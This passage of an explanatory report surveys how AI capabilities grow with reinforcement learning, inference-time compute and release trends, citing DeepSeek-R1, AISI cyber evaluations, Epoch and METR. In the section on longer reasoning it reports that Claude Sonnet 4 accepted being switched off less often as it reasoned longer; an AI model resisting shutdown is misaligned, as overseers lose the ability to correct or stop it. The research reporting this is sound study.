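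Suppose people writing about a question give the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an average loss of 0.67. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99. The model is now right much more often, but its loss on the human answers nearly triples to 1.85, so someone who saw only the loss would conclude that the training had damaged the model.

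### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this kind of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, which the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They first made a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went roughly as follows:

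1. The system took 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic whose answers software can check.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning first and then stating a result.
3. A program scored every answer. It compared mathematical results with the known solution, ran code against test cases, and gave credit for setting out the reasoning in the required format.
4. For each question, the algorithm subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divided by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
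5. It then adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two safeguards limited how far the model could move at once and how far it could stray from an earlier copy of itself.

If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets all 16 wrong 98% of the time.

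R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer, and it checked and reconsidered its work more often, although no one had given it examples of how to do so. Both its score and its answer length jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length. A Meta-led team, discussed below, estimated that this training took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining the base model. If the exponent were 0.1, as in the invented example at the start of this report, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have lowered the reducible loss by about 0.4%.

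R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Win rate on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
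| R1, stage 2 | Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Then fine-tuning on reasoning and other text | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Then reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The five models' scores differ by 21 percentage points on the mathematics and 63 on the open-ended requests. A forecast from pretraining loss would be the same for all five, because they come from the same base model.

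### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on a test of general knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) propose training compute as a common unit. They measure a model's score with and without a post-training method, then estimate how much training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the method. Dividing this estimate by the compute used to train the original model gives the compute-equivalent gain.

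Suppose fine-tuning raises the test score of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from 40% to 55%. If models without the fine-tuning reach 55% at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5. Published data often allow only a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

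Most of the methods in the 2023 survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also vary widely by task. They estimate that OpenAI's fine-tuning of InstructGPT produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The gain at following instructions may be so large mainly because extra pretraining does little for that skill.

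These numbers describe models now several generations old. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. On three tests of science and mathematics, the improvement in early reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute. This estimate includes the benefit of reasoning for longer when answering. It is probably too low for later models, since OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

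### S-curves for reinforcement learning

The Meta-led team, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-shaped function of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

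R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 1.7 in the largest run. At that value, a model has made 2% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

In that run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They predicted a ceiling of 0.645 from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within the margin of 0.02 that they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. A power law fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem.

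This is a good result, but the forecast was much easier than the ones for pretraining. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's loss from other models, across a factor of 10,000 in compute. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two, using the first half of a run to predict the rest of it. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. They also measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems.

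The ceiling is also less fixed than the irreducible loss, which depends on the text. In one recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, but slowed early progress. Some recipes that led early later fell behind, and the team's original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. So the law holds for recipes that engineers have already made stable, and each recipe has its own constants. The formula has no term for the model's size or pretraining, so developers have to start a new run for each new base model before they can forecast its performance.

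### Ord on the cost of further gains

A predictable curve can still rise slowly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimated slopes from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On o1's chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning was therefore about half as effective per tenfold increase, and going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. The slope on the o3 chart is similar, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

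Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates equate such a step with about 1,000 times as much inference-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, Ord concludes that a comparable step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. This is partly because a model in reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the result was right, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

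The early gains were cheap because companies started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that companies could afford one or two more jumps of this kind.

Ord admits that his figure of a million is rough. OpenAI's charts give no absolute amounts of compute and cover mainly one competition, and one of the two estimates he uses for the conversion comes from board games. He also assumes that the training recipe stays the same, but in the Meta-led experiments, better recipes made training more efficient and could raise the ceiling on performance. His prediction is hard to check against later models because the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall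 much faster in 2026, so their progress combines gains from pretraining and from the training after it. Still, his argument gives a reason to doubt that gains from training after pretraining will continue at the pace of the first two years.

### Transfer to other tasks

A forecast of gains on practice problems is of limited use if those gains do not carry over to other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but did not help on every task.

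Cheng and colleagues also tested forecasts by fitting curves to the first 200 training steps of the two Qwen runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, nearly double the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for programming and planning. The team had fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. These were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so nobody could have told from the fits which one each model would follow. The model trained only on mathematics then stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off like the S-curve.

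Scale AI, which prepares training data for several large developers, also sees limited transfer. Its product head, Chetan Rane, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning. He said that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. For each kind of task, trainers build a specialised practice environment, such as an imitation of a banking website.

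The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* adds that a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task from identical starting points, but they can't each run the same election campaign. Developers are betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will build general skills that carry over to tasks that can't be repeated, and the essay calls this an open empirical question.

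### New abilities or latent ones

Post-training may draw out abilities the base model already has, which testers could in principle find beforehand, or add new ones, which they could not. Researchers usually study which it does by giving the base model many attempts at a problem. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts, known as pass@N, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.001, that is 0.1% for one attempt and 64% for 1,024.

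On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues, like earlier researchers, mostly found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. The trained model was more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when both had many attempts. The next table uses two invented problems to show how this can happen.

| | Easier problem, one attempt | Harder problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1024 |
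|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.2% | 20% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.001% | 45% | 51% |

Training made the approach that works on the easier problem more common and almost eliminated the one the harder problem needs. Training also narrowed the range of approaches in the Qwen models. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort 16 answers by approach. The base model used an average of 3.24 approaches per question, and the trained model used 2.66.

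The DeepSeek team also believes that its base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The training method requires some existing ability, because the model learns nothing about solving a problem until one of its attempts succeeds. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares the process to generating synthetic data, in which developers use compute to find good answers and then train the model to predict them.

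Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model new approaches. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that pass@1024 can rise when training only changes how often a model uses approaches it already has. Their proof assumes a fixed set of approaches, so it shows that the BoxNet gains do not require new ones, but it does not rule them out.

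On present evidence, most of the measured gains look like existing abilities becoming more reliable. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because errors compound over a long task, as they do in all-or-nothing scoring. On a task with 200 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts. The second model may have no new knowledge, but testers would not have found its ability to complete the task by sampling complete attempts from the first.

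### Forecasts from pretraining alone

A forecaster can still learn something about the finished model from its pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models with 11 different compute budgets and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with better pretraining were still ahead after fine-tuning. Their largest budget was about 50,000 times smaller than that of DeepSeek's base model, and all the models had the same kind of fine-tuning.

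When models differ in post-training, one trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who looked only at compute would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

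One remedy is to forecast a range of scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped upper boundary to the scores that developers can reach with standard post-training at a given amount of pretraining compute. The boundary depends on the post-training methods available at the time, so it can move when someone finds a better one.

Another approach is to replace the loss with a more relevant measurement of the base model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the loss can be a poor predictor of later success, and that what matters is coverage, the probability the base model gives to good answers. Two base models could have the same loss while one solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million. Reinforcement learning would quickly improve the first and might never improve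 the second. Developers can estimate coverage by sampling many answers, at least for tasks that software can check and that the model sometimes solves.

Even a good estimate of coverage does not show which tasks the developer will choose for training, which is a business decision. Breaking into computers is well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check whether an attack worked and then restore the target, so a forecast from pretraining is especially likely to underestimate this ability. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, meaning that developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. If developers expect post-training to have a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on a dangerous task, they should have protections in place by the time the base model has a tenth of the pretraining compute at which they would otherwise expect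 the danger.

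## Capability gains from computation spent on answering

A developer finishes a model's post-training before release, but whoever runs the model decides how much computation it uses on each answer. This inference-time compute can multiply a test score several times over, though it is small compared with the compute used in training. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to write ten million tokens. Training Chinchilla, which is that size, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

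### Why the score rises while the loss stays the same

People spend extra computation in four main ways, often in combination:

1. **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may check and revise them.
2. **Repeated attempts.** The model answers the same question many times, and a program, a vote or a second network picks one answer.
3. **Search.** A second network scores unfinished solutions, and the system continues only the most promising ones.
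4. **Agents with tools.** The model works in many rounds, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again.

These methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the pretraining loss stays the same. The score rises because it depends on the whole procedure that produces an answer. When a model reasons, every token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can replace one hard prediction with many easy ones.

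A model can also answer a question many times and submit its most common answer. This works reliably only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. The most common of 1,000 answers is then almost certain to be right. If one wrong answer instead comes up 40% of the time, the most common answer will almost always be wrong.

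### The o1 curve

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with a chart showing that its accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for either reinforcement learning or inference. Ord later used the chart to compare the two. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such charts easily mislead, because a steady climb on a logarithmic axis requires exponentially more compute. The gains must also slow eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of visual puzzles, found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

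Repeated attempts added to the gain from reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9% to 13%, and it slightly lowered o1's score on a set of biology questions.

OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

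### Small models against large ones

A month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* whether more computation spent on answering could replace a larger model. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, 500 competition mathematics problems and sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. In some runs, a version of the model revised its own answers in sequence. In others, a second network scored each step of a solution, and the system used the scores to guide its search for a solution.

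Revising a single answer worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of simple repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. More search lowered accuracy on easy problems because it found wrong solutions that the second network scored highly, some of them padded with repetitive steps. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

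For the comparison with a larger model, Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total compute, counting training and use. A model with 14 times the parameters costs 14 times as much to train and to run. The small model can spend what it saves in training on longer answers. With six operations per parameter for each token in training and two in use, its allowance per answer, relative to its normal one, is

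k = 14 + 3 × 13 × (training tokens / tokens written in use)

If the developer expects the model to generate as many tokens in use as it was trained on, k is 53. It rises to 404 if the model will generate a tenth as many, and falls to about 18 if it will generate ten times as many. The small model could perform better on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when the expected use was light. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was a better use of computation.

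Later work took the substitution of computation for model size further. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test when it used a well-chosen strategy for spending computation on its answers. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared such strategies on eight open models. They found that no strategy was best overall, but the best result available from any of them kept improving as the computation budget grew. Both studies concern reasoning problems, where extra computation helps most.

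### More attempts, and the difficulty of choosing among them

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest method, which is to have a model attempt each problem many times independently, in this case up to 10,000 times. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On mathematics problems, the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%. These problems were graded only on the final answer, so lucky guesses may account for part of the rise. The Pythia models solved no competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

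For most models and tasks, the share solved after k attempts roughly followed

−log(share solved) = a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. This is the form OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding results, with attempts in place of training compute. Brown and colleagues say the fit is less exact than for training, and some curves depart from it clearly.

The formula gives the score only if there is a way to recognise a right answer. Software tests can do this for code, though 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. The mathematics word problems had no such checker. When the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of these problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly using the best method of picking one answer, by voting or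 with a scoring network, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### A power law made of exponentials

The power law was puzzling because, for a single problem with success rate p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both patterns can hold at once if a small share of the problems is extremely hard.

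Suppose a test has 1,600 problems. On a single attempt, a model has a 1 in 10 chance of solving each of 800 problems, 1 in 100 for another 400, 1 in 1,000 for 200, 1 in 10,000 for 100, 1 in 100,000 for 50, and 1 in 1,000,000 for the last 50.

| Attempts | Chance that a 1-in-100 problem is still unsolved | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 problem is still unsolved | Share of all problems still unsolved |
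|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% | 8% |

Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of unsolved problems, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. Each individual problem instead stays unsolved for many attempts and then becomes almost certain to be solved. The share of unsolved problems declines steadily because groups of problems reach that point one after another.

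Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then −log(average success) falls as k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies this distribution of hard problems. Data from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems fitted the explanation. An exception in a second dataset fitted it too. One model eventually succeeded on every item, so it had no tail of nearly impossible items, and its average improved faster than a power law.

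The explanation also leads to a forecast that takes less computation. A tester can estimate how single-attempt success rates are distributed and calculate the curve from that, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold. The method infers how many problems have success rates too low for the tester to measure, without having to tell those problems apart.

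Telling them apart often matters for safety. A tester who sees 100 failures at a dangerous task can't easily distinguish a success rate of 1 in 100, which produces that result 37% of the time, from one of 1 in 10,000. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success at the first rate, and about 6,900 at the second. The tester could know the average curve perfectly and still not know which rate applies to this task.

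### Larger budgets for current models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the broadest recent measurements. Its study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the model's input grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. Models could resubmit answers up to 999 times, and in half the runs they were told whether each submission was correct.

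Scores kept rising well beyond the usual computation budgets on research mathematics, on tasks in a computer terminal and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Making separate attempts helped most on standalone questions and least on tasks where a model had to build up work in a persistent environment. The runs with feedback gave models more help than they would usually get with a real mathematics problem, since people rarely have someone to mark hundreds of answers. These runs are more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked.

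AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that success on its break-in tasks rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average. Older models had levelled off sooner, so small budgets had been enough for them. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks.

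AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, across 289 software and break-in tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, break-in tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours.

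### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning worsens performance. One task was to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

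Some of their largest effects are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest, but length may not have caused the drop, since a model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers instead asked R1 for more or less reasoning, its accuracy hardly changed. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

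The reasoning budget can also affect what a model says about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed flat for R1. Trends on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. These are stated preferences from 2025 models, but a tester who used only short reasoning would have missed the change in Sonnet 4.

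### One training run, many levels of ability

OpenAI's programming model performed like an average contestant when allowed 50 submissions and like a gold medallist when allowed 10,000. Neither result is the model's true level, because what a trained model can do depends on its budget and tools. A risk forecast therefore has to state which budgets and tools it covers. A company that answers millions of routine questions cannot afford to spend a thousand times more on each one, but an attacker with one valuable target might. Tools improve and tokens get cheaper after release, so an unchanged model can become more dangerous. If its parameters are public, the developer cannot limit how much computation anyone uses to run it.

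Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains how inference scaling affects rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the EU's. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. He treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps, equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the pretraining compute, so the thousandfold gain in his example is plausible but far from certain. Someone who cares about only a few tasks could use 100,000 times the usual inference compute on each.

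The same shift reduces risk in some ways. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies at first. Stolen parameters are also worth less because the thief must pay for that computation. But access becomes less equal, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, citing an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times the ordinary price.

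Ord himself gives several good replies to the argument against training-compute rules. Models above the threshold also gain from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the most training. The gains from many methods also level off after a few orders of magnitude of added computation. Snell and colleagues found that extra search did little on problems the small model almost never solved, which supports this point. A threshold can therefore still pick out the most capable models, but falling below it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

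Ord suggests setting a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, or testing capability with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference-time compute, and the EU's AI Act lets regulators classify a model by what it can do. But a capability test still needs a budget. If a regulator allows $10 a run and the price of tokens then falls tenfold, an attacker can buy ten times as many tokens for the same $10, and the regulator has to test the model again.

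## Trends across released models

An outsider who wants to forecast the next model's performance usually can't afford to train a series of small ones. But many developers have released models, and anyone can compare the models' scores on standard tests. Researchers have related these scores to either training compute or release date.

### A few factors behind many test scores

Models from different developers do not fall on a single curve of score against compute, because some developers get much higher scores from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this by looking for a few combined scores, or factors, that would reproduce most of the differences between models. They used the results of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU and HumanEval. Three factors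 account for about 97% of the variation. The first accounts for nearly 80% and is roughly an average of all the tests. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

The method then uses two relations. Within a family f, the factor scores S rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

Across all families, accuracy on some other task is an S-shaped function of the same factors:

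accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. If a model trained on carefully chosen text with 10^22 FLOP has the same factor scores as a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23, the method treats them as equally capable and places them at the same point on the curve.

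Ruan and colleagues fitted the task curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then forecast the scores of the other 30. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. Scores that seem to jump in a family of five models followed a smooth S-curve once dozens of models filled the gaps. The team published its curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, with good results.

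They forecast GPT-4's score as an agent from the scores of weaker models. However, they calculated GPT-4's factor scores from its own results on simpler tests, so they were predicting one test result from others after the model existed. To forecast a model's score before training it, a developer has to use the first relation, which holds only within a model family. The method also needs some models that already score above chance on the task.

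### The best score for a given amount of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits an S-shaped curve to the upper boundary of post-trained scores on each of six tests, so that about 98% of the models fall below it. The data cover about 5,000 models with existing test results and more than 2,000 others that the researchers tested themselves. The table gives the height of each curve at 10^24 FLOP.

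| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on models from the next period. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

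This test is fairly lenient because it only counts how many models exceed the curve. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The researchers also compared the periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models.

Mathematics scores were much less stable. By their estimate, the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while its MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. A figure such as 54% for mathematics therefore means little without a date. A model's size seems to limit its knowledge more durably than its ability to solve problems, which developers can improve with better training.

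### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so the best-known trends plot ability against release date instead. Most tests are useful for only one to three years before models approach the top score, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. When several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit. GPT-4 scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

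Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Two straight lines fitted the records better than one. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. Resampling the data gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between the two rates, and put the break anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis.

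Epoch AI separately compared four measures of progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and linked it to reasoning models. The dates of the acceleration and the models' release match only loosely, since OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

The faster rate has roughly continued. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

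### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

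P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time an agent spends on them, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

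Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the fit starts. METR (2026) gave these doubling times when it released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. The other columns are calculated from the doubling times.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
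| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 290 times |

Someone forecasting two years ahead would get answers that differ by a factor of more than 20, all from the same measurements.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, because models crossed it earlier, when the horizon was growing more slowly. In METR's earlier estimates, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 for o1 in 21 months, mostly across the easy stretch. It then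 rose by about the same factor, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in only 11 months.

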